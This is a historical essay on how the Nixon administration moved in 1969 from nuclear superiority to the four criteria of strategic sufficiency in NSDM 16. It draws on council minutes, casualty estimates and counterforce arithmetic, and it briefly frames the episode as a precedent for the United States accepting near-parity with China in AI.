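# Nixon's doctrine of strategic sufficiency and what it implies for a leading AI power

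## How the United States lost its nuclear lead by 1969

In 1969, President Richard Nixon's administration adopted strategic sufficiency as its standard for American nuclear forces. Under this standard, the United States would keep enough weapons to deter attack and coercion but would no longer have to be ahead of the Soviet Union. A secret directive, National Security Decision Memorandum 16 (NSDM 16) of 24 June 1969, set four criteria for sufficiency.

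Nixon had won the presidency a few months earlier on a promise to restore American military pre-eminence, so strategic sufficiency was a retreat. He made it while the United States still led by most counts of weapons. That makes it a possible precedent for artificial intelligence (AI), where the United States may have to decide whether it can accept near-parity with China, with the best Chinese systems trailing the American ones by a few months or a small margin of capability.

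### The terms of the nuclear debate

Nuclear superiority is a lead in nuclear forces large enough that leaders think it useful in a war or a crisis. Americans who believed in it usually pointed to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States put its bombers and missiles on the highest alert of the Cold War and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba. The example is weaker than it looks because the settlement also needed concessions from both sides, including the withdrawal of American missiles from Turkey (Burr, 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*).

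Two countries are at parity when neither side's forces give it a usable advantage, even if the numbers differ. A country with 1,000 missiles and a country with 700 are at parity if each can still destroy the other after being hit first. The ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage is called a second-strike capability. Submarines are the standard example. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, valued the Navy's Polaris missile submarines because they could threaten Soviet cities even after a Soviet first strike.

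In September 1963 McNamara also put numbers on "unacceptable", telling the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that deterrence required forces able to kill 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. This became assured destruction, the planning standard that measured deterrence by the damage a second strike could certainly do. The percentages were a judgement about what would frighten Soviet leaders, and they changed over time. Planners had used 40 percent of the population in 1961–62 and were down to 20 percent by 1967.

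Counterforce means targeting an enemy's weapons instead of its cities, for example by striking a bomber base before the bombers take off. Its appeal was that destroying Soviet missiles on the ground would leave fewer to hit American cities, which planners called damage limitation. Even when the American advantage was greatest, its expected results fell short of what its supporters hoped. According to Burr, the Joint Chiefs calculated in June 1961 that a pre-emptive American attack would severely damage only 42 percent of Soviet strategic attack forces.

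Damage limitation mattered most to America's allies, whom the United States protected by threatening to use nuclear weapons, a policy called extended deterrence. One example was West Berlin, a Western outpost deep inside East Germany that was hard to defend with conventional forces. President Kennedy's plan for a Berlin crisis began with small military probes and ended, if all else failed, with general nuclear war. Such a threat is easier to believe when the country making it expects to suffer less damage than its enemy.

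Two new technologies unsettled this in the late 1960s. A MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) puts several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target. The Air Force planned three for its Minuteman III missile, and the Navy planned ten for Poseidon, the successor to Polaris. An ABM (anti-ballistic missile) system is designed to shoot down incoming warheads. The Soviet Union had one near Moscow, and President Johnson's administration planned a light American system to defend against China. MIRV was partly a response to ABM, since a defender facing three warheads per missile needs far more interceptors.

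### Why the totals mattered less than the silos

The 1962 figures below come from the State Department's *A Study of US-Soviet Military Relationships 1957-1976* (1967), a top-secret staff paper. The 1968 figures come from Time's (1968) check of the candidates' claims shortly before the election, and roughly describe the forces that faced Nixon when he took office in January 1969. ICBMs are land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles.

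| | United States, 1962 | Soviet Union, 1962 | United States, late 1968 | Soviet Union, late 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 78 | 38 | 1,054 | 900 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 96 | 60–80 (1961) | 656 | fewer than 80 |
| Intercontinental bombers | 1,788 | 175–200 | 646 | about 150 |

The Soviet bomber figures leave out medium bombers, which could reach the United States only on one-way missions and numbered over 900 in 1962 and some 700 in 1968. The 1968 figure for Soviet submarine missiles may be low, since State Department analysts had already counted about 100 by 1964. The total American lead in missiles and bombers fell from more than six to one to about two to one. That was still a large lead, and the totals alone don't readily explain why anyone spoke of parity.

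The United States lost its nuclear lead because the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. In 1962 the Soviet missiles stood on "soft" sites, which had no protection against blast, and were so close together that the whole force could be covered with only 20 aiming points. Two-thirds of them were still soft in mid-1964. The Soviet Union then began to put its missiles in hardened silos, which were concrete shafts spread far apart. The number of hardened ICBMs on the Joint Chiefs' target list rose from 263 in July 1966 to 638 a year later.

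A rough calculation shows what this did to counterforce. By the analysts' figures, a one-megaton warhead could wreck an airfield from 1.5 miles away, but had to land within 0.4 miles to destroy a silo built to withstand 300 pounds of pressure per square inch. The Minuteman missile of the time had a "circular error probable" (CEP) of about one mile, which means that half of all shots would fall within a mile of the target. If misses scatter evenly around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped way, the chance of landing within a distance *r* is

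P = 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

which gives 79 percent for the airfield and about 10 percent for the silo. To have a nine-in-ten chance of destroying one silo, the Air Force would have had to fire about 20 missiles at it, before allowing for those that failed in flight, and well over a third of them were expected to fail. Against 638 silos that comes to more than 12,000 warheads. The United States had about 4,000 intercontinental warheads in all.

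The result depends heavily on accuracy. With a CEP of a quarter of a mile, which the Air Force projected for Minuteman III, the chance that a one-megaton warhead destroys a silo rises from 10 percent to over 80. The new missiles would carry much smaller warheads, so the real gain was smaller, but it was enough to sustain hopes of counterforce in Washington and give Moscow reason for alarm. Submarines offered more lasting protection, because better accuracy doesn't help an attacker who can't find the target. The Soviet missile submarine force was still weak in 1968, but State Department analysts thought it could match or pass the American one in the mid-1970s.

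The Joint Chiefs' casualty estimates also show the change. For January 1964, they put American deaths at 96 million if the Soviet Union struck first and 48 million if the United States did. For January 1968, the figures were 112 million and 91 million. Striking first would have reduced American deaths by half in 1964 but by less than a fifth in 1968. The American ability to retaliate hardly changed over the same period. An all-out second strike on Soviet cities would have killed 77 million people in 1964 and 81 million in 1967. The United States could deter an attack as well as ever, but it had lost most of its ability to limit the damage to itself in a nuclear war. Superiority had seemed useful because of that ability.

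### The State Department study of December 1967

Officials in Washington understood this more than a year before Nixon took office. The staff study of 18 December 1967 had eleven participants, including Foy Kohler, a former ambassador to Moscow, and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a Soviet specialist who later joined Nixon's National Security Council staff. They estimated that a Soviet second strike could now kill 80 to 100 million Americans, compared with 25 to 35 million in early 1965. They concluded, "Mutual deterrence is here and likely to persist for at least the next decade."

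They did not think the United States had fallen behind. It had more than three times as many long-range bombers and about four times as many intercontinental warheads as the Soviet Union, and over 50 percent more total explosive power. They expected the Soviet Union to match the United States in ICBMs during 1968 and pass it in total megatonnage in 1968 or 1969, while MIRV would raise the number of American warheads to about 8,000 by 1976. They did not think any of this would endanger the American deterrent in the next five years or so, though they noted that some qualified military experts disagreed. They also saw a growing recognition in the government that superiority had "limited meaning", at least in a military sense, once each side could destroy the other.

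The State Department group acknowledged that Americans had badly misjudged the nuclear balance before. In June 1961, when the government still feared a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, the official estimate was that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 ICBMs. The Air Force thought it had at least 120, and the State Department thought it might have as many as 200 ballistic missiles. By 1967 analysts believed that the Soviet Union had had four ICBMs in mid-1961. The United States had therefore held clear superiority in years when many of its officials thought it was losing. The group concluded that perceptions of the balance probably mattered more in international relations than the balance itself.

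The paper's concerns were therefore political. It expected Soviet leaders to feel freer to intervene in places such as the Middle East and Africa, calculating that Washington would be slower to oppose them, but it did not expect a Soviet attack on the United States or Western Europe. It also expected allies to question extended deterrence more closely. Europeans had already become less confident that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them, and if Washington could not reassure its allies, some might drift towards neutralism or want nuclear weapons of their own.

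Officials had said both that the United States would stay superior and the Soviet Union could not hope to compete, and that approximate parity was coming and the two sides should manage it by agreement. The group advised them to drop the words "superiority" and "parity" and speak instead of the "adequacy or sufficiency" of the American deterrent. They should explain that the United States was doing as much as deterrence needed, because doing more would speed up the arms race and doing less would risk its security. This wording answered two criticisms the group expected from abroad, that American programmes were driving the arms race and that American protection was weakening.

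This was shrewd advice on public language. It left open how many weapons would suffice, so a reader of such a statement could not have told whether the government was planning for 1,000 missiles or 2,000.

Donald Quarles, Secretary of the Air Force under President Eisenhower, had already argued for "sufficiency" in 1956, when Democrats in Congress were demanding more bombers. Nixon was Eisenhower's Vice President at the time. Quarles said that a mere margin of superiority in aircraft would not save either side from catastrophe in a total war, and that what mattered was the absolute power each side could deliver and how well that power would survive an attack. The United States was then far ahead, and he used sufficiency as a reason to stop buying more. In 1967, State Department officials used the same idea to describe a United States whose lead was no longer useful.

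### What Nixon promised in 1968

By the summer of 1968, evening news programs were discussing nuclear parity. In an ABC commentary, *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, Downs (1968) interpreted the Kremlin's willingness to discuss arms reductions as a sign that Soviet leaders believed they had reached parity with the United States.

In its August platform, the Republican Party (1968) complained that "parity with the Soviet Union has been made the controlling doctrine" in many critical areas of defence. It accused the Johnson administration of having "frittered away" American advantages, and warned that the Soviet Union was moving to cancel the lead entirely by the early 1970s. The party argued that superiority had "proved its worth" in the Cuban missile crisis, and presented North Korea's recent seizure of the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, as an early example of what would follow without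 it. It pledged a programme "to restore the pre-eminence of U.S. military strength".

The programme fell short of the pledge. It called for better missile submarines, faster military innovation, stronger intelligence and a less wasteful Defense Department, but set no number of missiles or ratio to Soviet forces. Elsewhere in the platform, the party endorsed international arms limits, provided that they restrained all major powers proportionately and came with guarantees against cheating. A Republican president could later have cited that sentence, though few voters would have taken it for the party's main message on defence.

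Nixon sharpened the attack on 24 October, twelve days before the vote, in a CBS radio address that the American Presidency Project lists as "The Security Gap". He said, "We have a gravely serious security gap," and warned of a "survival gap" by 1970 or 1971, when the country might be irretrievably behind in the most critical areas.

Nixon's figures were unreliable. He said that Eisenhower had left office with a 50 percent lead in ICBMs and that this lead had since become marginal. Time put the 1961 lead at ten missiles to five. Nixon also said that the Soviet Union was now 50 percent ahead in bombers, but he was counting 700 medium aircraft that could not fly home without refuelling. Even with those included, the Soviet lead was roughly a third, about 850 to 646. He left out submarine-launched missiles, in which the United States led by more than eight to one. Vice President Hubert Humphrey,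 his Democratic opponent, called the speech Nixon's "most irresponsible attempt to mislead the American people" (Humphrey, 1968, *Remarks, Vice President Hubert H. Humphrey, Albuquerque, New Mexico*).

Nixon was nevertheless right about the trend, since the Soviet force of land-based missiles was growing fast and the American one was not. His mistake, or his campaign's, was to treat the numbers as what mattered. More American missiles would have improved every comparison he made on the radio but done little about several hundred hardened Soviet silos.

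The preface to a volume of *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's official documentary record, describes it as "surprising news" to Nixon, on taking office in January 1969, that the Soviet Union had reached rough strategic parity since his time as Vice President. Only the extent of the Soviet gains can have surprised him, since he had spent the autumn campaign warning that the American lead was nearly gone. He had blamed Democratic mismanagement, which implied that a better-run government could restore the lead. He had also told the public that staying ahead was the way to keep the peace, and that was still his stated position when his staff began a secret review of what American nuclear forces could achieve.

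## Deciding whether superiority could be recovered

Nixon ordered a review of American military posture and the balance of power on 21 January 1969, his first full day in office. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, sent the order to the State Department, the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in *National Security Study Memorandum 3* (NSSM 3). The study would cover nuclear and conventional forces and consider a wide range of strategies and budgets for each.

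A steering group led by David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, ran the study, with one member each from the State Department, the Joint Chiefs, the CIA and Kissinger's office. It had until 1 July to report to the Review Group, a committee under Kissinger that prepared business for the National Security Council. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that he wanted "reasoned criteria" for military programmes and a less emotional public debate. William Burr thinks such studies were also meant to keep the departments too busy to interfere with White House decisions (*The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options*, 2005; the SIOP was the American nuclear war plan).

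By about 1 February, Nixon's National Security Council staff had a paper, "Strategic Policy Issues", that estimated what each side could do to the other. Burr quotes its estimate that even after a Soviet first strike, American forces could kill 40 percent of the Soviet population, about 90 million people, and would keep that ability into the 1970s. Deterrence of an all-out attack therefore looked safe for some years. In the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 8* (1969), dated 3 February, Nixon asked for a separate technical study of the reliability of the weapons and their command system.

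The council discussed the strategic balance on 14 and 19 February. The next day, in the White House's *National Security Study Memorandum 24* (1969), Nixon moved the deadline for the nuclear part of the study up to 1 May. He also added a question about how Soviet leaders saw the balance and might react to American plans, and the case against trying to regain superiority came to depend on the answer.

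### The five options

The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting* for 19 February are rough notes, mostly in half-sentences, but the argument is easy enough to follow. Kissinger began by cautioning that the council could not expect a conclusive answer, because deterrence depends on what the other side believes and nobody can prove why an attack has not happened. He then went through five options from the Review Group, starting with the most ambitious. He described the existing American posture as "a little short of having a significant edge".

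"Dominance" meant an overwhelming lead, ideally one that would let the United States strike first and suffer little in return. Kissinger's argument for it was mainly about Europe. He said the United States had had a first-strike capability in 1962, and that dominance might restore it for NATO's benefit and bring political and psychological advantages. He probably overstated the capability of 1962, since in June 1961 the Joint Chiefs had expected little of a pre-emptive attack.

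Kissinger argued against dominance on the grounds that a superiority of 5 to 1 would be hard to recapture and that the damage the United States would suffer in a war was constantly increasing. By a rough count, the Soviet Union had about 1,130 intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and bombers in late 1968, and the United States had 2,356. For a 5 to 1 lead, the United States would have needed about 5,650, some 3,300 more than it had, and then another five for every one the Soviet Union added.

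"Improving the balance" was a more modest attempt to move ahead. The notetaker did not record Kissinger's arguments on it, but judging by his description of the existing posture, its appeal was probably that a limited build-up might have given the United States the significant edge it narrowly lacked. But the Soviet Union would still have had its second-strike capability. Washington would have paid for a margin that it could not use in a war and that Moscow could cancel by building more.

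"Maintaining the balance" meant keeping roughly the existing relationship between American and Soviet forces as the Soviet forces grew. The American deterrent was in good condition, so there was a reasonable case for keeping it that way. Kissinger objected that American forces would become "demonstrably less" useful for protecting allies. Hardened silos were already reducing the value of a constant lead, and Europeans could work this out.

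"Stable deterrence" meant a force designed only for deterrence. Packard made much of the case for it later in the meeting, while discussing missile defence. He called American missile submarines an "excellent deterrent" and said that a second strike did not require more offensive weapons. He also thought that ABM defences around missile and bomber bases would protect the second strike without threatening the Soviet Union. That would have helped crisis stability. But stable deterrence would have weakened extended deterrence, because the president would still have been promising to risk American cities for West Berlin after he had stopped trying to limit damage to them.

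"Minor deterrence", usually called minimum deterrence, called for the smallest force. Kissinger dismissed it as "fashionable at MIT and Harvard". Its supporters thought that a small force able to survive an attack would deter as well as a large one, at less expense and with less provocation. Critics worried that it left little margin for error and no ability to strike military targets. Burr notes in his history of the American nuclear posture that McNamara had already rejected a version that relied on submarine missiles.

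Nixon did not want the council to consider it either. "Leave out option on minimum deterrence," he said near the end of the meeting, though he then told his advisers to "take a look at those options" in their review. The notes don't make clear whether he still wanted the departments to study that option or only the other four.

### Packard's verdict and Nixon's doubts about NATO

Packard told the council that neither side had dominance. He said there were two ways to regain it, both with serious problems. The United States could try to destroy the Soviet offensive force before it could strike back. This would take heavier and more accurate missiles, because bombers would arrive too late, and nothing could reliably destroy the submarines. The United States could instead protect its own cities with ABM, but the Soviet Union could defeat this cheaply by adding missiles and MIRVs, or by concentrating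 its attack on part of the defence.

When Nixon later asked what the different strategies would cost, Packard said that dominance was "damn near impossible" and that money was not the main obstacle. Strategic forces were a small enough part of the defence budget that spending 20 percent more on them "isn't that much".

Nixon had not given up on the idea easily. He argued that if the United States could defend its cities, its threat to strike first on behalf of its allies would be much more credible. Packard answered that even defending the cities would not really provide a first-strike capability. Gerard Smith, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, added that protecting the population had historically signaled preparation for a first strike. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, did not want the council to worry so much about Soviet opinion, but he agreed that defending the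 cities was impossible.

General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then said that he would support an ABM system that gave the United States a first-strike capability, "destabilizing or not", if he thought it feasible and affordable, and that it wouldn't bother him. "Wouldn't bother me either," Nixon replied. "Nuclear umbrella in NATO a lot of crap. Don't have it."

The umbrella was the American promise to deter attacks on Western Europe with nuclear weapons. Nixon seems to have meant that nobody should believe this promise unless the United States could strike first and survive, which it could not. One angry sentence in rough notes is weak evidence on its own, but Burr reports that the notes from the previous week's meeting also show concern about the weakness of American guarantees to allies. Nixon had no plan to tell the allies this. A moment later he said that the United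 States should keep targeting the shorter-range Soviet missiles aimed at Europe because NATO was sensitive about them, although Wheeler had just pointed out that this left fewer weapons to protect the United States. Four days later Nixon flew to Europe, where he visited NATO headquarters.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

A simple example shows what Packard was up against. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose the Soviet Union has 1,000 missiles in hardened silos, the United States aims two warheads at each, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its silo. If one warhead's failure has no bearing on another's, the expected number of surviving missiles is

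1,000 × (1 − 0.8)² = 40

Those 40 surviving missiles could have destroyed 40 cities, even without the missiles on submarines. The attack would have used 2,000 warheads, half of the American intercontinental stock. A third warhead for every silo would have cut the survivors to eight. To bring the expected number of survivors below one, the United States would have needed five warheads per silo, or 5,000, which was more than it had.

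Assigning two warheads to each target was close to actual practice. By Burr's figures, the most limited pre-emptive option in the 1971 war plan used about 3,200 weapons against 1,700 targets, mainly Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces outside cities. The assumed 80 percent chance of a warhead destroying its target was generous. The existing Minuteman's chance was about 10 percent, so two warheads per target would have left about 810 of the 1,000 missiles.

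The assumption of independent failures also favours the attacker, and no president could have tested it in advance. If American planners had underestimated the strength of the silos, or if all the missiles shared a guidance fault, the second warhead would often fail for the same reason as the first. In the extreme case, where the second warhead fails whenever the first does, 200 missiles survive instead of 40.

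An American president who struck first would also have had to assume that the Soviet Union would not launch its missiles before the attack arrived. The council discussed the same problem from the American side. "We say glibly we will fire on warning. Who's sure?" Nixon asked. Wheeler confirmed that American radars had given false signals in the past. Nixon concluded that American planners should assume confusion would keep the missiles from leaving in time. That assumption was cautious for a defender, but an attacker who relied on Soviet commanders hesitating too would face an attack by the whole Soviet force if he was wrong.

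### The May study of Soviet reactions

Packard's group sent Kissinger its review of nuclear strategies in May. On the 16th Packard followed it with a short memorandum, the Department of Defense's *National Security Study Memorandum 3 (Strategic Part)* (1969), on one finding he thought especially important. The group had compared the force the United States already planned to have in 1978 with two larger ones. Both had more offensive missiles and more missile defence, and both would keep American deaths low if the United States struck first. The more ambitious force, Category I, would also substantially reduce American deaths if the Soviet Union struck first.

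Packard gave two sets of results, one assuming that the Soviet Union kept to the high end of existing intelligence projections and the other assuming that it built more weapons in response. He expected no special response to the planned American force, so its figures are the same in both sets.

| | Category I | Category II | Planned force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual cost | $18–21 billion | $15–19 billion | $15 billion |
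| American deaths if the US strikes first, no Soviet response | under 10 million | under 30 million | 90 million |
| The same, after a Soviet response | 60–130 million | 105–145 million | 90 million |
| American deaths if the USSR strikes first, no Soviet response | 55–75 million | 80–140 million | 140 million |
| The same, after a Soviet response | 145 million | 140–145 million | 140 million |

The United States could have had Category I, and with it something close to dominance, for $3–6 billion a year more than it already planned to spend, if the Soviet Union had not responded. But the Soviet Union was expected to respond with more missiles, MIRVs, bombers and defences, which would erase most or all of the gain. Category II could then leave the United States worse off than its existing plans would. To recover the original benefit, Washington would have had to spend another $1–6 billion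 a year, for a total of $19–23 billion, and there was no reason to think that Moscow would not respond again.

The key judgement had come from a working group on foreign reactions, which thought Soviet leaders would see either force as a threat to their deterrent and possibly as a bid for a first-strike capability. The group judged that the Soviet Union had the technology and money to offset either one and was "highly likely" to do so. It also expected East–West tension to increase.

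An advocate of superiority could still have objected that the forecast looked nine years ahead and that, at the favourable end of the range, Category I would have saved 30 million American lives even after a Soviet response. Packard also didn't estimate what the response would cost the Soviet Union, whose economy was much smaller than the American one. If the cost was high enough, an expensive race might have been a reason to go ahead. But the United States would have paid up to 40 percent more for a force that might also have led to 40 million more American deaths than the existing plan. Once the Soviet Union had responded, neither larger force saved any lives in a Soviet first strike, so any benefit depended on an American president starting a nuclear war.

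The planned force could still kill 40 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 65 percent of Soviet industry in retaliation, but 90 million Americans would die even if the United States struck first. On 11 May, after a command exercise on a flight back from Florida, Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that the President obviously worried about the "lightly tossed about millions of deaths".

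Later studies gave no new reason to seek dominance. According to Burr, officials concluded in a report dated January 1972 that American forces could not destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear force, and so could not significantly limit damage to the United States or its allies.

### Vietnam, the budget, Congress and the talks

Nixon also had political and financial reasons to avoid an arms race. The Office of the Historian describes how a worsening economy and a tightening federal budget constrained his administration's defence plans. This is clearest in the half of NSSM 3 on conventional forces. In *U.S. Military Posture*, a memorandum written after a council meeting in September 1969, Kissinger advised Nixon to reject two of five conventional strategies because they would leave no money for domestic and other non-defence programmes he had already committed to. Nixon approved a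 cheaper strategy, which gave up the aim of fighting large wars in Europe and Asia at the same time.

The budget is a weaker explanation for the nuclear decision. Packard's 20 percent increase would have come to $3 billion, enough for the cheapest version of Category I, and he had told the council that this was not very much. Nixon made a similar point to the French president, Charles de Gaulle, on 28 February. He said that both superpowers wanted to reduce the financial burden of the arms race, but that he would not make his decision "on a financial basis" (Office of the Historian, *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*). Nixon had good reason to tell an ally this whether or not he believed it, so Packard's private remark is better evidence.

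Vietnam affected the nuclear question in another way. Nixon told de Gaulle that 85 percent of North Vietnam's weapons came from the Soviet Union, and he hoped Moscow would use its influence to help end the war. A race for nuclear dominance would hardly have encouraged Moscow to help. There is little sign, though, that the council weighed dominance against Soviet help in Vietnam, and the February discussion of dominance was mostly about missiles and submarines.

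Congress would have been a serious obstacle to any programme on the scale of dominance. Even the limited ABM system that became Safeguard was already in trouble there. At the February meeting Nixon complained that intellectuals were "getting hysterical about ABM" and said the administration must not appear to be starting another round of the arms race or doing the bidding of the military-industrial complex. Packard suggested promising never to build a system costing $50 billion or $100 billion. Such a promise would have ruled out the kind of defence of American cities against the Soviet Union that dominance required. Still, Packard had rejected city defence on technical grounds before anyone discussed how to present the decision. Opposition in Congress made it easier to accept a conclusion the President's advisers had reached for other reasons.

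Nixon's advisers wanted arms talks more than he did. William Rogers, the Secretary of State, told the council that the new Non-Proliferation Treaty would oblige the United States to negotiate in good faith. "We're under the gun," he said. Nixon replied that the treaty did not fix the subject or the date. He had already written to Laird on 4 February that he might delay the talks until there was progress on the Middle East and Vietnam, and that he wanted to keep open, at least in public, the possibility of no talks at all. He did not give up superiority to get talks. The prospect of talks did affect the timetable, however. In *NSSM 28*, Kissinger asked for a parallel study of American negotiating options by 15 May, two weeks after the new deadline for the nuclear review. Officials needed some idea of what forces the United States required before they could decide what to trade away.

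On this evidence, Nixon acknowledged parity more than he chose it. He and Wheeler both said they would have been comfortable with a first-strike capability if the United States could get one. They changed policy because that capability was hard to get, and they showed no sign of thinking superiority undesirable. Walter Poole's *JCS and National Policy 1969–1972*, the official history of the Joint Chiefs, treats sufficiency as an old policy with a new name, which is consistent with Nixon adjusting to a strategic balance that had changed before he took office.

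Nixon could still have spent billions more each year on Category I in the hope that the Soviet Union would fall behind, but he decided against it. He was less willing to consider a smaller force. He told the council to leave out minimum deterrence, and in his May memorandum Packard compared the planned force only with larger ones. Packard had a good argument against buying more weapons, but he did not show that the United States needed all the weapons it already planned to buy.

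## Defining how much was enough

Nixon's advisers had decided that the United States could not recover its lead, but they still needed a standard for the forces it should keep. By late May 1969 the National Security Council staff had proposed one with four conditions in a paper called "U.S. Strategic Posture: Basic Issues". American forces should be able to retaliate well enough to deter a surprise attack, give the Soviet Union no reason to strike first in a crisis, prevent it from doing significantly more damage than it would suffer, and protect the United States against small or accidental attacks.

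The staff argued against both a build-up and cuts. According to the official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, they were highly confident that the United States could deter attacks on American territory however Soviet forces developed. They did not expect the United States to look markedly superior again, because Soviet leaders were unlikely to give up their hard-won gains. But they thought unilateral cuts would almost certainly make allies doubt American resolve, even if the deterrent stayed sound.

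### From the staff paper to NSDM 16

Kissinger's Review Group went through the paper page by page on 29 May. Lieutenant General F. T. Unger, a senior planner for the Joint Chiefs, proposed a fifth condition, that American forces should be able to "ensure relatively favorable outcomes if deterrence fails". He argued that the outcome of a nuclear war should be measured by the weapons each side had left as well as by deaths and ruined factories. Laird's office objected that this was not "a specific capability which can be achieved". The group put Unger's condition in the paper as the view of the Joint Chiefs, with the objection beside it.

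The objection was fair. A planner can calculate how many missiles must survive to destroy a given number of cities, but no force guarantees a favourable outcome for long if the other side can keep building. Some of the staff's own conditions had the same problem to a lesser degree.

The council discussed the paper on 13 June. Nixon said that accepting parity or inferiority would put the United States in a "tough" diplomatic position in a crisis. Rogers replied, "We need sufficiency, not parity." Sufficiency depends on what a force has to do rather than how it compares with the other side's, so Rogers was offering Nixon a way to stop claiming superiority without conceding that the Soviet Union had caught up. Wheeler was unconvinced and wanted the President to base his decision on strategic objectives, not a theoretical definition.

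Kissinger wanted to use the definition in preparing for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, which began that November. On 17 June he sent Nixon briefing papers for the next day's council meeting and recommended that the council endorse the four criteria. He thought they would set "clear guidelines for the SALT talks and for consultations with our allies", according to a note to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*. Officials could check whether the United States would still meet the criteria under any proposed limit on missiles. They could not have used superiority or Unger's condition in this way, because Moscow was not going to sign a treaty that guaranteed either.

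At the meeting on 18 June, Nixon said that the four criteria "add up to massive retaliation, don't they? This isn't adequate." Massive retaliation was Eisenhower's policy of threatening a full nuclear attack in response to aggression. Nixon had told the council in February that the policy once gave the United States "freedom to act" but no longer did. He seems to have objected in June that the criteria would preserve his ability to destroy the Soviet Union but give him nothing to use against a smaller attack. He asked for further study.

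Six days later Nixon adopted the criteria anyway, almost word for word as the staff had written them. NSDM 16, the National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969), is one page long. Nixon told all agencies to use them "for planning purposes" and "pending further studies", and he limited them to nuclear attacks on the United States. Kissinger had wanted the criteria partly for consulting allies, but they did not cover attacks on allies.

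Nixon ordered the further study on 8 July. In the National Security Council's *U.S. Strategic Capabilities* (1969), he asked Laird to report by 1 October on how well American forces could deter and respond to attacks that were less than all-out. He also wanted measures of a war's outcome besides surviving people and industry, such as surviving military forces, which Unger had asked for in May. Finally, he asked whether the criteria, then two weeks old, needed changing.

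### Retaliation after a surprise attack

The first criterion called for "high confidence" that the American second-strike capability would deter an all-out surprise attack on American strategic forces. The United States could count on submarines at sea and missiles whose silos the Soviet Union could not reliably destroy. Bombers could survive only if they were ready to take off, and Wheeler put the share on alert at 25 percent, according to the Office of the Historian minutes of the February council meeting. The United States also needed a command system that could still get an order through after the attack.

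Analysts could test this with the assured destruction calculation McNamara's staff had used. They would assume a surprise attack, subtract the weapons it destroyed, allow for failures and Soviet defences, and estimate the damage the remaining weapons could do. Unlike McNamara, who had set a minimum percentage for this damage but kept changing it, Nixon set none.

The missing percentage mattered because the estimates varied so much. On 12 February the officers who prepared the nuclear war plan had briefed the council on the likely results of a nuclear exchange. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff history, they expected between 58 and 87 percent of the Soviet population to survive, so between 13 and 42 percent would die. American forces would have easily met McNamara's 1967 standard of 20 percent if 42 percent died, but would have failed it if only 13 percent did. Under NSDM 16, an official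 could have called either result sufficient.

Nixon also didn't specify in his criterion how many kinds of weapon had to survive. On 18 June he asked how anyone could talk of a Soviet first strike if the United States could maintain "30% a.d.", presumably meaning assured destruction of 30 percent of the Soviet population. Laird answered that the United States would have to keep relying on bombers. If submarines and bombers together were enough, the country could lose its land-based missiles in a surprise attack and still meet the criterion. If each kind of force had to be able to retaliate alone, the country would need far more weapons and would have to protect every silo.

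### No reason to strike first in a crisis

A government that expects terrible retaliation may still strike first if it believes that war is coming anyway and that it will lose less by starting it. The second criterion addressed this danger by requiring forces that left the Soviet Union "no incentive" to strike first in a crisis.

A simple model shows what an incentive means here. Let *F* be the deaths a country expects if it strikes first, *S* the deaths it expects if its enemy does, and *p* the chance that the enemy will attack if it waits. If its leaders care only about their own country's deaths, and waiting costs nothing when no attack comes, striking first makes sense to them when

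p × S > F, or p > F/S

With the Joint Chiefs' casualty estimates for January 1964, *F/S* is one half, so a president reasoning this way would have struck once he thought a Soviet attack more likely than not. With their estimates for January 1968, when going first offered less advantage, it is 0.81, so he would have had to be more than 81 percent sure of one.

NSDM 16 applied this reasoning to Soviet leaders. The United States could reduce their temptation to strike first by protecting its own weapons, so that a first strike would destroy few of them and save few Soviet lives. To that extent, the forces needed for retaliation also served crisis stability.

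But a count of deaths leaves out that Soviet leaders also had to worry about losing their own missiles if they waited. If American warheads became accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, Soviet commanders would have a new reason to fire early. The council discussed such weapons on the day it considered the criteria. In the State Department minutes, Laird said that Moscow could not interpret the American MIRV programme as a threat to hard targets, and he and Packard said that submarines could not navigate precisely enough for that. Wheeler expected good accuracy from Minuteman III and wanted MIRVs because they could hit more targets. Smith thought both countries would be worse off with MIRVs in ten years. Near the end of the meeting, Nixon said, "First strike, counterforce can be an asset."

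The notes are rough and Nixon may have been thinking aloud, but the remark is hard to reconcile with crisis stability. The criterion as written covered only Soviet incentives, so the remark does not contradict it. The United States could have met the criterion with well-protected forces while also building weapons that would give an American president an incentive to strike first or make Soviet leaders fear that he would. Nixon did not address the Soviet fear of a disarming attack until 1971, when he expanded his public definition of sufficiency.

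### Damage compared with the Soviet Union's

The third criterion kept part of the old goal by setting a relative standard. The United States had to deny the Soviet Union the ability to cause "significantly more deaths and industrial damage" than the Soviets themselves would suffer. An American force that could always kill 40 percent of the Soviet population might deter an attack however many missiles Moscow had, but it could still fail this criterion if the Soviet Union became able to kill more Americans.

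The United States would then have had to threaten more damage or suffer less. It could aim more warheads at Soviet cities, build missile defences and shelters, or destroy more Soviet weapons before they were fired. Advocates of superiority had long wanted many of the same programmes. Nixon said on 18 June that estimates of each side's capability should include civil defence.

Still, the damage criterion required less than superiority. It allowed the United States to be equal or slightly behind, while Unger's condition would have required it to come out ahead. The damage criterion was also one-sided, since it ruled out a large Soviet advantage but allowed a large American one.

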